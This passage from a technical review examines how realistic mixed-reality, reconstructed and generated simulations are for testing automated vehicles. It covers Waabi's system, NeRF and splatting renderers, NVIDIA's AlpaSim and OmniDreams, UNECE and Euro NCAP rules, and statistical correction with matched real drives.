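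The truck's onboard computer runs a version of Waabi's simulator, Waabi World. According to FreightWaves' *Waabi introduces mixed reality testing system for autonomous truck safety*, the simulator relies on generative AI and neural simulation instead of traditional physics-based methods. Urtasun says the whole process takes a few milliseconds. At 25 metres per second, a truck travels 12.5 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, compared with about 2.5 metres during the longest insertion delay in Sim-on-Wheels. If Urtasun's figure covers everything from the arrival of the sensor data to the finished blend, Waabi has largely solved the delay problem, but the article gives no measurements.

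Urtasun wrote in July 2025 that the method had been central to Waabi's testing for more than two years. Tech Brew's *How Waabi is combining reality and simulations to test AVs* (2025) reports that it allows thousands of closed-course tests a day. To complete 2,000 tests in ten hours, one truck would have to start a new one every 18 seconds, so the tests are probably short encounters or divided among several trucks. Running many tests helps find faults, but all of them could contain the same rendering error.

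How much the tests can show depends partly on which sensors the system alters and how much of the scene it changes. Waabi's *Intelligence in motion* lists radar among the truck's sensors, but Urtasun names only lidar and cameras as examples of altered sensors. If the radar data are not altered, they will not include a virtual car, and software that combines the sensors may assign that car lower confidence than it would a real one. Urtasun also says that the system can create new lighting and environmental conditions. Changing the light on the whole scene alters the real background, which loses part of the advantage of using a real camera.

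The article contains no comparison between drives with a real hazard and drives with its virtual copy. Waabi does publish a realism score of 99.7%, and its technology page describes mixed-reality testing right beside it, but the score belongs to the fully simulated version of Waabi World. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, explains how the company calculates it. Engineers rebuild a real drive in the simulator, let the same version of the driving software drive the copy for some tens of seconds, and compare the two paths:

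$$\text{Realism score} = (1-\text{average relative distance})\times 100$$

Comparing matched drives is a sound method because it can reveal errors that overall statistics would hide. Urtasun points out that a simulator can produce the right number of hard brakes for the wrong reasons. For example, the truck might brake for nonexistent pedestrians in simulation and for nonexistent tyre fragments on the real road.

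The score is harder to judge because the article does not define what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance driven, a truck that covers 500 metres in 20 seconds could average 1.5 metres from its real path and still score 99.7%. That error may be harmless along the road, but sideways it could put the truck in the next lane. Calculated the same way, the 1.09-metre difference in Sim-on-Wheels would score 99.8% over 500 metres, even though it was longer than the car's braking distance.

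Urtasun gives five examples, with scores from 99.0 to 99.8%. All show lane changes or merging, and none shows an emergency stop. The article doesn't give the number of matched drives or the lowest score. An average over many uneventful drives could stay above 99% even if the simulated truck avoided a crash that happened in reality.

A simulator's realism score does not necessarily apply to mixed-reality tests. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports that Waabi World models the truck's gear shifts and the time its computer needs to process sensor data. A mixed-reality test uses the real truck and computer, so errors in those models no longer matter. But inserting simulated hazards adds other errors, so the test could be more or less realistic than the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the general point in their mapping study that including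 real-world content does not by itself show that simulated and physical test verdicts agree.

Urtasun says every developer that uses simulation for automated vehicles should publicly demonstrate that its simulator is realistic. Waabi could apply the same standard to its mixed-reality tests. A truck would brake repeatedly for a soft dummy car on the track and then for a virtual copy of it, and Waabi would publish the stopping distances.

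### Which platforms blend the images

Other projects, such as the German test environment MiRE, also use the term "mixed reality" but show the vehicle an entirely virtual scene. *Mixed Reality Environment for Testing Automated Vehicle and Pedestrian Interaction* (Seifert, Riener and colleagues, 2021) describes combining virtual reality with a moving vehicle-in-the-loop test so that a person and an automated car can meet without physical danger. A body-tracking system transfers the pedestrian's movements to a figure in the virtual street.

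*MiRE, A Mixed Reality Environment for Testing of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) uses a real pedestrian, who can hesitate, turn back or misjudge the car in ways that dummies and scripted figures can't. The paper compares this approach with proving-ground tests and reports realistic results, which it describes as preliminary. But the realism comes from the pedestrian's behaviour. The street is simulated, so MiRE is a ViL test.

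*Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) also puts a real person into a virtual street, this time on a bicycle test bench. The automated car stands on another bench, with its camera facing a screen that displays the scene at 60 Hz. The car's own lens and sensor therefore process the cyclist, but there is no real street in view, and filming a screen has the same drawbacks as in the fog-chamber experiment.

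Bolovinou and colleagues demonstrated vehicles that share data by radio in 2026, using three real vehicles and a virtual one at a double T-junction. They could not synchronise the real vehicles exactly with the simulation, and they calculated perception scores inside the digital twin, with artificial position errors, instead of comparing them with the real vehicles. In *Speed planner implementation for autonomous vehicles in an urban context*, Jekl, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) combined mixed reality with a digital twin to test how software chooses a car's speed in town. Both tests concern planning or cooperation rather than camera realism.

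Work on depth cameras is closer to Sim-on-Wheels. In *Building a vision-based mixed-reality framework for autonomous driving navigation*, Argui, Guériau and Ainouz (2023) combined real and virtual objects in one scene, using cameras that record colour and depth. They began with KITTI recordings and then used depth maps from a ZED 2, the stereo camera model that Shen and colleagues mounted on their car. Blending is easier in depth images because there are no colours or shadows to match. But a virtual obstacle with perfect depth data may be easier to detect than a real one, whose stereo data usually has gaps and ragged edges.

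| Platform | What the driving software receives | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-on-Wheels, Shen and colleagues | Real camera images with virtual objects | Virtual objects and people |
| Renault Zoé, Piperno and colleagues | Real lidar data with virtual objects | Virtual road users; a real dummy in some runs |
| Mixed Reality Testing, Waabi | Real camera and lidar data with virtual objects | Virtual road users and objects |
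| Depth-camera framework, Argui and colleagues | Real depth data with virtual objects | Virtual objects |
| *MiRE* | Fully virtual scene | Virtual figure that a real person controls |
| Coupled test benches for cars and cyclists | Camera images of a fully virtual scene on a screen | Virtual cyclist that a real person controls |

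## Editing and reconstructing recorded drives

Live mixing requires a real car on a closed track, a safety driver, and software that finishes each image within a fraction of a second. Testers can avoid these requirements by combining synthetic content with recordings of ordinary drives. They can insert a hazard into the recorded images, or use the recording to rebuild the street in three dimensions and let the driving system steer a simulated car through it.

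### Inserting a hazard into a recording

Software adds a hazard to a recorded drive much as it does in live insertion, by tracking the camera, rendering the hazard and blending it in, but it can take as long as it needs and use later frames. At 50 km/h, a car 20 metres from a signpost is 5 metres from it about a second later. A stereo camera then measures the post's depth 16 times more accurately, because stereo error grows with the square of the distance. The software can use the later measurement to decide whether the post hides an inserted pedestrian in the earlier frame.

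The drawback is that the test is open-loop. The recorded driver saw an empty street and did not brake, so the test can show how far away the system first detects the pedestrian, but not whether the car would have stopped.

Some recent methods use a generative model to produce the lighting instead of calculating it. In *R3D2*, Ljungbergh, Taveira and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to make inserted road users look as if they belong in the scene. They rebuilt recorded streets as 3D scenes, deleted the real road users and put computer-generated copies in the same positions. A rendering of the altered scene might show a car with the wrong lighting and no shadow, while the original photograph showed how it should look. The model learned from many such pairs to make the renderings look like the photographs.

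The Fréchet inception distance (FID) around the inserted objects fell from 30.0 to 10.6, close to the unedited reconstruction's 9.0, which shows that the objects look plausible as a collection. Their pixel-by-pixel match with the real objects improved much less. The peak signal-to-noise ratio rose from 19.4 to 20.5 decibels, compared with 27.9 for the unedited reconstruction, so the squared error was still about five and a half times the reconstruction's. Some of the copies were slightly the wrong size or in the wrong place, and the model occasionally learned from them to reshape or move objects. The model also processes each frame separately, which can make an object flicker.

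Ljungbergh and colleagues scored only the images and did not run a detector on them. They had nearly everything needed to do so, including 1,057 copies that the model had not seen in training, each with recorded images of the real road user in the same position. Running a detector on both versions would have shown how often it finds the copy but misses the original, or the reverse, which FID does not measure.

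### Turning a recording into a street

To let the car leave its recorded path, software has to produce images from positions where no camera has been. Two methods dominate. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that gives a colour and a density for every point in the scene. Gaussian splatting instead represents the scene as a cloud of soft, coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids, which a graphics processor can draw far faster. Both calculate a pixel's colour $C$ by following the line of sight outwards from the camera:

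$$C=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the colour and opacity of the $i$-th point or ellipsoid along the line. The product is the share of its light that gets past everything in front of it. During training, the software renders the recorded views and adjusts the scene until they match the photographs.

Reconstructing a scene from photographs is difficult because many different scenes produce the same photographs. Suppose a patch of wall 20 metres away has a brightness of 140. A model can reproduce that pixel with a solid wall of brightness 140. It can also place a half-transparent smudge of brightness 100 in mid-air, 5 metres from the camera, in front of a wall of brightness 180, because 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 180 = 140.

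If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels then moves one metre sideways, the wall shifts by 50 pixels and the smudge by 200. The smudge now appears in front of a different part of the wall, and the patch it used to cover is too bright. Driving forwards reveals this error much less clearly. For a patch 2 degrees from the direction of travel, one metre of forward movement separates the smudge from the wall by only 7 pixels. A car driving down a street therefore records little that would expose such errors, which become visible when the test car leaves the recorded path.

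Surfaces that the camera never recorded are another source of error. When Ljungbergh and colleagues turned reconstructed road users by 20 degrees, the FID around them rose from 9 to 45, because the footage showed them from only a few angles.

Pedestrians are even harder to reconstruct. NeuRAD, a NeRF method for driving scenes, treats every moving road user as a rigid body, which suits a van but not a person whose legs are moving. In the dusk test, it would therefore tend to reproduce the street better than the pedestrian.

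### What a sideways step costs

Measuring these errors properly requires photographs taken away from the recorded path. *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2024) takes them from public datasets in which cars drove the same road several times in different lanes. The researchers reconstructed each scene from some of the drives and compared the renderings with photographs from another lane. Averaged over nine methods, the peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from 20.7 decibels near the recorded views to 15.6 in the other lane, so the squared error more than tripled. Some of this increase may come from changes in light and traffic between the drives.

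Han and colleagues compared images, whereas Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) compared detections. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, they ran three object detectors on real frames and on NeuRAD's renderings of the same views. They left out night and heavy rain because no neural renderer for driving data could handle lens flare or water spray. Even on the recorded path, mean average precision (mAP) on the renderings was 58% lower for FCOS3D, 48% lower for PETR and 24% lower for BEVFormer. All three received the same images, so the gap depended heavily on the detector. In *NeuroNCAP*, UniAD had shown almost no gap.

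The researchers adapted the detectors to the renderings by training them further on photographs altered to look like NeRF images. This narrowed the gap, but it lowered PETR's mAP on real images from 38.6 to 31.4. A developer who tests the adapted detector but installs the original in the car has not tested the detector the car uses.

The next table shows the adapted models' mAP, with detection agreement in brackets. Agreement measures how closely detections on rendered images match those on the real images, where 100 is a perfect match. MapTRv2 maps lane markings, crossings and road edges instead of detecting road users.

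| Images | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer | MapTRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 30.9 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 60.6 |
| Rendered, on the path | 23.3 (62) | 27.5 (71) | 32.3 (77) | 59.2 |
| Rendered, 1 m to the side | 19.9 (43) | 25.4 (64) | 29.6 (68) | 51.5 |
| Rendered, 2 m to the side | 16.5 (40) | 22.2 (54) | 26.9 (60) | 39.6 |

The mapping model's score fell by a third when the viewpoint shifted two metres, which is little more than half a lane. Poor rendering may not be the only cause, because an unusual view can be difficult even in a perfect image, and the researchers had no real photographs from the shifted positions for comparison.

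A related experiment suggests that unfamiliar views matter a great deal. When the researchers turned the rendered camera by 30 degrees, MapTRv2 scored 19.3. After they added rotated renderings to its training data, it scored 43.3 on the same kind of image. Running these models on Han and colleagues' pairs of photographs and renderings would help separate the two causes, at least for lane markings and other fixed objects.

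Newer methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. *WildCity* (2026) compares three splatting methods at 1, 3 and 5 metres from the recorded path, and all of them get worse with distance. Two show increasing blur, broken road surfaces and floating fragments, while the paper's own method stays visibly more stable. *EVolSplat4D* (2026) reports clear lane markings at 3 metres, but its fastest version loses quality in the background. These comparisons concern images, so they do not show how much worse today's detectors perform with each metre.

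### Driving through a reconstructed scene

A closed-loop simulator renders the reconstructed street from wherever the driving system has steered the car. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting the openpilot driving software, uses three current examples, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. NVIDIA released AlpaSim with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each. At every step, AlpaSim renders the camera images, the driving system chooses a path, and a controller and a physics model move the simulated car. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that AlpaSim checks for collisions and road departures using a separate ground surface and map, so the scoring does not depend on how clear the images are.

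AlpaSim's scenes are faithful only near the recorded path. According to *Argus* (2026), the simulator therefore keeps the car within 4 metres of it on either side. The car can move into the next lane but can't take a different turning. The limit also restricts tests of emergency swerving. In NVIDIA's own evaluations, a crash counts only if the car is still within the 4-metre limit, so if a car swerved around a pedestrian and hit a wall 5 metres from the recorded path, the crash would not count.

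Other road users can be unrealistic too. *Argus* and *Lao Siji* describe AlpaSim tests in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does. If the test car brakes for something the human driver ignored, the car behind may run into it. This could explain why NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision in 6.9% of 574 AlpaSim scenes and a rear collision in 5.3%, as reported in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026). If following cars could not brake, many of these rear collisions would be false alarms, even if the images were perfect.

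The largest comparison with real driving is the NVIDIA study by Luo and colleagues, which found correlations above 0.9 between real drives and their reconstructed copies. NVIDIA attributes this work to AlpaSim, although the paper describes the simulator only as an internal one based on neural reconstruction. Highly correlated results can still differ. If a simulator always placed the nearest vehicle 2 metres too far away, its distances would still have a correlation of 1 with the real ones. Luo and colleagues' formula cancels such an offset, but a single pass or fail result from the simulator is not corrected for it.

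In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) let a DAVE-2 network steer a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich. They rebuilt the street in CARLA and ran the network there twice, once with CARLA's own images and once with images from Gaussian splatting.

| Measure | Real car | Splatted images | CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
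| Route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Share of path outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67% | – |
| Average steering jitter (rad/s) | 1.17 | 0.87 | – |

Both simulated versions used CARLA's vehicle model, so the images probably explain why only one failed. Real images also removed the failures in the harder scenario of the scale-car trial. But as in that trial's second room, three runs of each kind are too few to rule out chance.

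The paths agreed less well than the verdicts. With splatted images, the car spent two-thirds of its route outside the corridor, by about half a metre on average. On a street narrowed by parked cars, that can be enough to scrape one. The test also had no moving road users, which *Cam2Sim* cannot yet reconstruct. It is good evidence that splatted images can keep a camera-based network on the road, but it provides no evidence about braking for a pedestrian.

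The network finished every run even though the splatted images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of only 16.7 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 37 brightness steps out of 255.

### Generated streets

Developers of driving simulators use the term "world model" for a video generator that responds to the car's movements. NVIDIA's OmniDreams starts from one camera image and a simplified map with lanes and boxes for road users, then generates the following frames as the car moves. Basant and colleagues describe Waymo's World Model, also from 2026, as a related system that generates camera and lidar data from driving inputs, scene layouts and written prompts.

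Such a model has learned from many other drives what streets look like, so it is not tied to the recorded path as a reconstruction is. Basant and colleagues compared OmniDreams with NuRec, the splatting renderer that AlpaSim normally uses, on Fréchet video distance, the video equivalent of FID. The two scored similarly near the recorded path, but NuRec's score worsened sharply with distance from it, while OmniDreams' score stayed much more stable.

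Errors in generated video, by contrast, build up over time, because each new frame depends on earlier generated frames and can carry over their mistakes. In 20-second drives, the best version's video distance rose from 96 in the first five seconds to 268 in the last five. A generated street can keep drifting even if the car stays in its lane, whereas a reconstruction may look poor two metres off the path but recovers when the car returns.

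To check whether OmniDreams gives useful test results, Basant and colleagues ran four driving models through 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec. The order of the models by number of incidents was the same in both. They call this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, but the comparison uses NuRec in place of real drives by these models. The ranking was also easy to reproduce, since three of the four models were Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras, two cameras and one, and even a fairly unrealistic simulator could show that a system drives worse when it sees less.

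*Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside NVIDIA, by a team from Toyota and the University of North Texas. The team ran the same planner on recorded images and on the images an OmniDreams simulation produced for those frames. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop matched on 99% of frames.

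This result is encouraging, and more informative than an image score because it measures what the planner does. But half the frames differed by more than the median, and in most frames of an ordinary drive it is obvious whether to go or stop. Disagreement on the few frames where a pedestrian steps out would barely change the 99% agreement. The comparison also used frames from the recorded drive, so it does not test the views where a simulator is most useful. Zhu and colleagues limited their simulated drives to four seconds to keep the generated images undistorted.

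OmniDreams also produces video in blocks of 0.53 seconds, and in AlpaSim the car commits to a path for the whole block. At 50 km/h, it travels 7.4 metres in that time. If a pedestrian appears just after a block begins, the car may cover a third of its stopping distance in the dusk test before it can respond. A car that replans every tenth of a second would do better on the road than in this simulator, so the test would produce a false alarm.

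For short manoeuvres, testers may not need to generate new images. Zhu and colleagues kept the recorded photographs and updated only the speed and position that the planner receives. Over a few seconds, the car stays close enough to its recorded path that the view changes little. When two versions of a planner performed differently on an event in OmniDreams, this method agreed with OmniDreams about which was better in about 70% of cases. Scoring the planned path without driving it agreed no more often than chance. The reference was again a simulator, so these figures do not show how well either method predicts a real drive.

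### Compared with live mixing

| | Live mixing | Insertion into a recording | Reconstructed street | Generated street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Real images of the test site | Real images of the recorded road | Rendered from a learned model of the road | Generated from one image and a map |
| Freedom of movement | Anywhere on the site | None | A few metres from the recorded path | Wider, but errors build up over time |
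| Vehicle motion | Real | As recorded | Simulated | Simulated |
| Main cost | A car, a site and a driver for every run | One drive, then computing | One drive and a reconstruction, then computing | Heavy computing for every run |

Live mixing has the most faithful background. Inserting objects into a recording preserves this advantage only if the software leaves the other pixels unchanged. R3D2 redraws the whole image, so it loses the advantage. Reconstructed streets look much more like photographs than CARLA's do, but Lambertenghi and colleagues classify such images as synthetic in their mapping study, even when a model has learned to produce them from real recordings.

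Testers can't let a car brake hard for virtual pedestrians in city traffic, so they blend virtual objects into live sensor data only at closed sites. Recorded drives come from ordinary roads, and NVIDIA's public dataset alone contains 1,727 hours from more than 2,500 cities. For an end-to-end network that reacts to its surroundings, a slightly imperfect image of a city street may be a better test than a perfect image of a car park.

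Live mixing has a clearer advantage in freedom of movement, because the camera supplies a real view wherever the car goes on the site. A reconstruction is least reliable when the driving system does something the human driver did not, which is often what the tester wants to examine.

Live mixing also keeps the real vehicle's motion, but insertion delays the images while the car is moving. A simulator can avoid this delay by pausing its clock while it renders. R3D2 takes about 75 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics card, which would add 1.9 metres to the stopping distance in a live test at 25 metres per second. In a simulation, the same rendering time only makes the run take longer. A simulator that pauses its clock has to add the delays of the car's own computer artificially, and AlpaSim has a setting for this.

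The strongest argument for recorded drives is that they are faster to repeat than live tests. The 900 scenes supplied with AlpaSim amount to five hours of driving, and a developer can repeat all of them after every software change, on many computers at once. Repeating five hours of live tests with one car takes five hours plus the time to reset each scenario. Generating video reduces this advantage. Zhu and colleagues needed 17 seconds of computing for one short drive in OmniDreams, compared with 0.9 seconds when they reused the recorded photographs.

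## What research reviews and test rules accept as proof of realism

Researchers, regulators and safety-rating organisations accept different kinds of proof that a simulated or mixed-reality test is realistic enough for a developer to use as evidence of safety. Much of that proof does not show whether the test gives the same verdict as a real one.

### What 235 studies measured

The 2026 mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues gives the broadest view of what researchers offer as proof. On 4 May 2026, the team searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed literature, for work from 2018 onwards on automated driving, testing and the relationship between simulation and reality. The search returned 4,195 publications, of which 3,186 had a verifiable peer-review process. The team excluded 2,899 of these as irrelevant and 52 as surveys, which left 235 studies.

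For each study, they recorded which parts of the proposed method were real and, separately, which parts of the comparison used to evaluate it were real. This matters for mixed reality because a method can use a real car and camera even if its developers check it only against another simulation.

Perception is a target of 105 studies, and 56 of these concern cameras alone. Mixed reality appears as a remedy in 21, but that category includes more than blended camera images, so probably fewer than 21 studies cover blending. The table shows what the 235 studies measured. A study can appear in more than one row.

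| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | 34 |
| None reported | 23 |

Of the 61 studies that combine two or more of the first four kinds of measure, only three combine all four. As safety outcomes, 26 studies report collisions and only eight report how often the system passed or how often a person had to take over. Another 16 studies contain no substantive evaluation, and 15 of those propose a remedy for the gap.

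Only seven studies include the car's estimate of its own position among their research targets, and none treats it as the main part of the gap. This matters for mixed reality, where an error in the car's measured heading can shift a distant pedestrian by almost their full width.

Outsiders can seldom check the results, because 188 of the studies (80%) release no code, data or other material. Only seven release a dataset.

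The mapping study includes only peer-reviewed work, which excludes industrial reports, so it reveals little about what companies such as Waabi do internally. It also relies on one database. The team refined the search terms until the search returned ten studies they already knew, so finding those ten is weak evidence that it found the other relevant studies.

Three reviewers independently classified the ten known studies and reached an agreement score of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But they divided the last 2,074 publications among themselves, and usually only one person decided whether to include each one. So the counts are a good guide to what researchers commonly measure, but small differences between the counts mean little.

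### From image to behaviour to verdict

According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, a difference in the images may change how the system drives, which may change the test verdict. Each effect needs its own evidence, and their data do not show how many studies provide it.

The first link needs experiments that change one factor at a time while the system drives, not just a better similarity score. Each version needs several runs because results can vary even when nothing has changed.

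The second link depends on how close the test is to the pass/fail boundary. In the dusk test, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. If a rendering fault reduces the detection distance from 35 metres to 25, the car brakes later but still passes. But if a much smaller fault reduces the distance from 22 metres to 20, the car hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h.

Simulator experiments can show that a visual difference can change whether a driving system passes a test. To show that the difference makes the simulator wrong about a real car, testers need matched real drives with the same system and the same rule for passing. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that testers must allow for normal variation between runs and for differences in timing and in how they apply the rule.

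A single agreement rate is no substitute for the full counts of passes and failures that they ask researchers to report. Suppose a team runs 100 tests both artificially and in reality, with these results:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes artificial test | 90 | 2 |
| Fails artificial test | 3 | 5 |

The verdicts from the artificial and real tests agree in 95% of cases, but predicting a pass every time would have been right in 93%. The artificial test also missed two of the seven real failures. Those two cases are false confidence, and the agreement rate obscures them because most of the tests are easy passes.

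A team would have to repeat about 300 passed artificial tests on a real car, without a failure, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 such passes would fail in reality. The main comparison in the four-way scale-car trial included only 29 real runs.

### UN and EU rules

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules. Its guidelines on testing automated driving cover virtual toolchains (the simulator and the models and software that work with it). According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the compared scenarios. For example, a team that had compared its inserted pedestrians with real dummies only at noon would have to justify relying on them at dusk.

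Similar principles already apply to less automated cars. UNECE's regulation on driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible, includes an annex on how to assess the credibility of virtual toolchains.

In June 2026, the forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel texts, a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement and a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 one. The UN Regulation is number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

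Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Their test environments, including virtual tools, must meet credibility criteria. The Global Technical Regulation went to the vote with a late amendment on this subject, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes as requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

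The rules leave manufacturers considerable freedom in how they prove realism. In a session report published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell.

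This approach could let a new method such as mixed reality count as evidence before anyone has written a detailed rule for it, but assessors have to judge the evidence themselves. A structural similarity of 0.93 might impress an assessor who does not realise that most of the image was a photograph. Monitoring can expose such mistakes only after the car is on public roads.

Detailed guidance was still in draft when the forum adopted the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a revised version for a meeting in September 2026.

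The European Union has its own regulation on the type approval of fully automated vehicles, but it leaves member states free to regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has published technical guidance on the credibility of virtual testing toolchains.

The public summaries of the UN rules mention simulation, track tests and road trials, but not blended sensor data, though the full legal texts may still cover it. Either way, the duty to document a toolchain's limitations would reasonably apply to a mixed-reality test, because a simulator draws the hazard. For Sim-on-Wheels, the documentation would have to include the insertion delay of up to 98 milliseconds and the missing street lamps and headlights.

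### Perfect perception in Euro NCAP's virtual tests

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets much more specific requirements. Its *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, lets manufacturers use simulation to predict part of a car's rating.

The manufacturer first compares its simulation with its own physical tests. It then uses the simulation to predict the result for each cell in a grid of situations, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car at different car speeds and points of impact. Euro NCAP picks some cells at random, repeats them with a real car and compares the results with the predictions.

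For crossing pedestrians, the simulation has to meet these limits:

- The braking curves must reach a similarity score of 0.5.
- The time to collision when emergency braking starts may differ by up to 0.25 seconds.
- The time to collision at the warning may differ by up to 0.5 seconds.
- The impact speed may differ by up to 1 metre per second.

These values are provisional. At least 75% of Euro NCAP's verification tests in each group of scenarios must meet the criteria.

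The protocol also states that "perfect perception can be assumed", so the simulation may treat every object in the sensors' idealised field of view as certain to exist. The virtual sensors must match the positions, viewing angles and range of the real ones, and the virtual pedestrian must match the dummy's dimensions. But the requirements for the virtual pedestrian do not mention clothing or texture. In a simulated dusk test, the car could respond the same way to a pedestrian in a dark coat as to one in a white coat.

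This is a sensible simplification for testing when and how hard a car brakes once it has detected someone. But, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, passing the procedure does not show that the car's perception is robust. The physical checks use the real sensors, so a missed pedestrian could appear as a mismatch with the prediction, though the checks cover only some of the cells, and a quarter of those checks can fall outside the limits without invalidating the simulation.

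Euro NCAP's scoring makes late detection harder to notice. Before comparing the simulated and real braking curves, Euro NCAP shifts the simulated one in time so that braking starts at the same moment in both, which removes the error that a late detection would cause. In the standard range of tests, separate limits on timing and impact speed can still reveal that error. The extended range uses only the curve score, so a simulated car that brakes half a second earlier than the real one could still score well.

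The protocol does not mention blended sensor data. It also allows perfect perception, which gives manufacturers little reason to make their simulated images more realistic.

Rule-makers have no standard measure for setting a limit on camera realism. ASAM, an industry standards organisation, notes that quality criteria exist for vehicle dynamics models but that sensor simulation has no standardised metrics. *Measuring the unmeasurable* (Khan, November 2026) still describes the same gap.

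ASAM began a project in December 2025 to create a common data format for simulation-quality measures, with weights that depend on the intended use. It plans to release the standard in July 2027. Participants include BMW, Mercedes-Benz and several simulator companies. Authorities could use the format to set minimum requirements, but it could also store misleading whole-image scores, so someone still has to show which scores predict test verdicts.

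### Correcting many artificial tests with a few real ones

An artificial test does not have to be perfectly realistic to be useful. Luo and colleagues corrected a simulator's average with matched real drives, a method known as control variates. The method treats the artificial test as a black box, so it could also work with mixed reality.

Suppose a team measures the gap between the stopped car and a dummy. The average gap is 3.0 metres in 20 real tests, 3.8 metres in mixed-reality copies of those tests, and 3.5 metres in 1,000 further mixed-reality tests. The average in the further tests is 0.3 metres smaller than in the 20 copies, which suggests that the 20 situations were slightly easier than usual. With a weight of 0.9, the corrected estimate for real driving is 3.0 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 2.73 metres. The 0.8-metre error in the mixed-reality tests cancels out because the correction uses only the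 difference between two mixed-reality averages.

The best weight $\beta$ and the resulting variance are

$$\beta=\frac{k}{k+n}\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(F,G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

As in the earlier formula, $F$ and $G$ are the real and artificial results, with $n$ pairs and $k$ extra artificial tests. The correlation between $F$ and $G$ is $\rho$. The variance of $\hat\mu$ describes how much the estimate would change if the team repeated the whole experiment.

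Without the correction, the variance would be $\operatorname{Var}(F)/n$. As the number of artificial tests grows, the factor in brackets approaches $1-\rho^2$. The artificial results can predict a share $\rho^2$ of the variation in the real ones. Extra artificial tests shrink that share's contribution to the variance toward zero, but only more real tests can reduce the rest.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Share of variance left, $1-\rho^2$ | Real tests needed to match 100 uncorrected ones |
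|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 19 |

A correlation of 0.7 removes about half the variance, but a correlation of 0.3 removes only about 9%. These figures assume unlimited simulations. With the 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations that Luo and colleagues had for intersections, even a perfect correlation would have removed only 85% of the variance. They removed 83% for the distance to the nearest vehicle.

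The method also works for verdicts if each failure counts as 1 and each pass as 0, because the average is then the failure rate. In the example with 100 paired verdicts, the correlation is 0.64 despite the 95% agreement, so artificial tests could remove at most 41% of the variance. In the published verdicts from the LeoRover experiment, the correlation is about 0.53, so artificial tests could remove at most 28%.

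When the correlation is low, a second model can learn to predict the real result from the artificial one and the test conditions. For the four-legged robot, this raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. But training the model used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the final variance was only about 6% lower than without correction.

The calculation assumes that all the tests, real and artificial, are independent samples of the conditions in which the car will drive. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often choose situations because they are interesting or dangerous. If the pairs come from clear days and the extra tests include fog, the corrected average also depends on untested assumptions about fog. The pairs must use the same driving software, and they may no longer represent the car after an update.

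Rare failures are the hardest to estimate. If the true collision rate is 1 in 1,000, a set of 138 paired drives has an 87% chance of containing no real collision. When it contains none, the estimated covariance is zero, so the artificial tests have no effect on the result, and the estimated collision rate is zero with no apparent uncertainty. Testers can include more near-collisions among the pairs, but they then have to weight each result by how often that situation occurs on the road.
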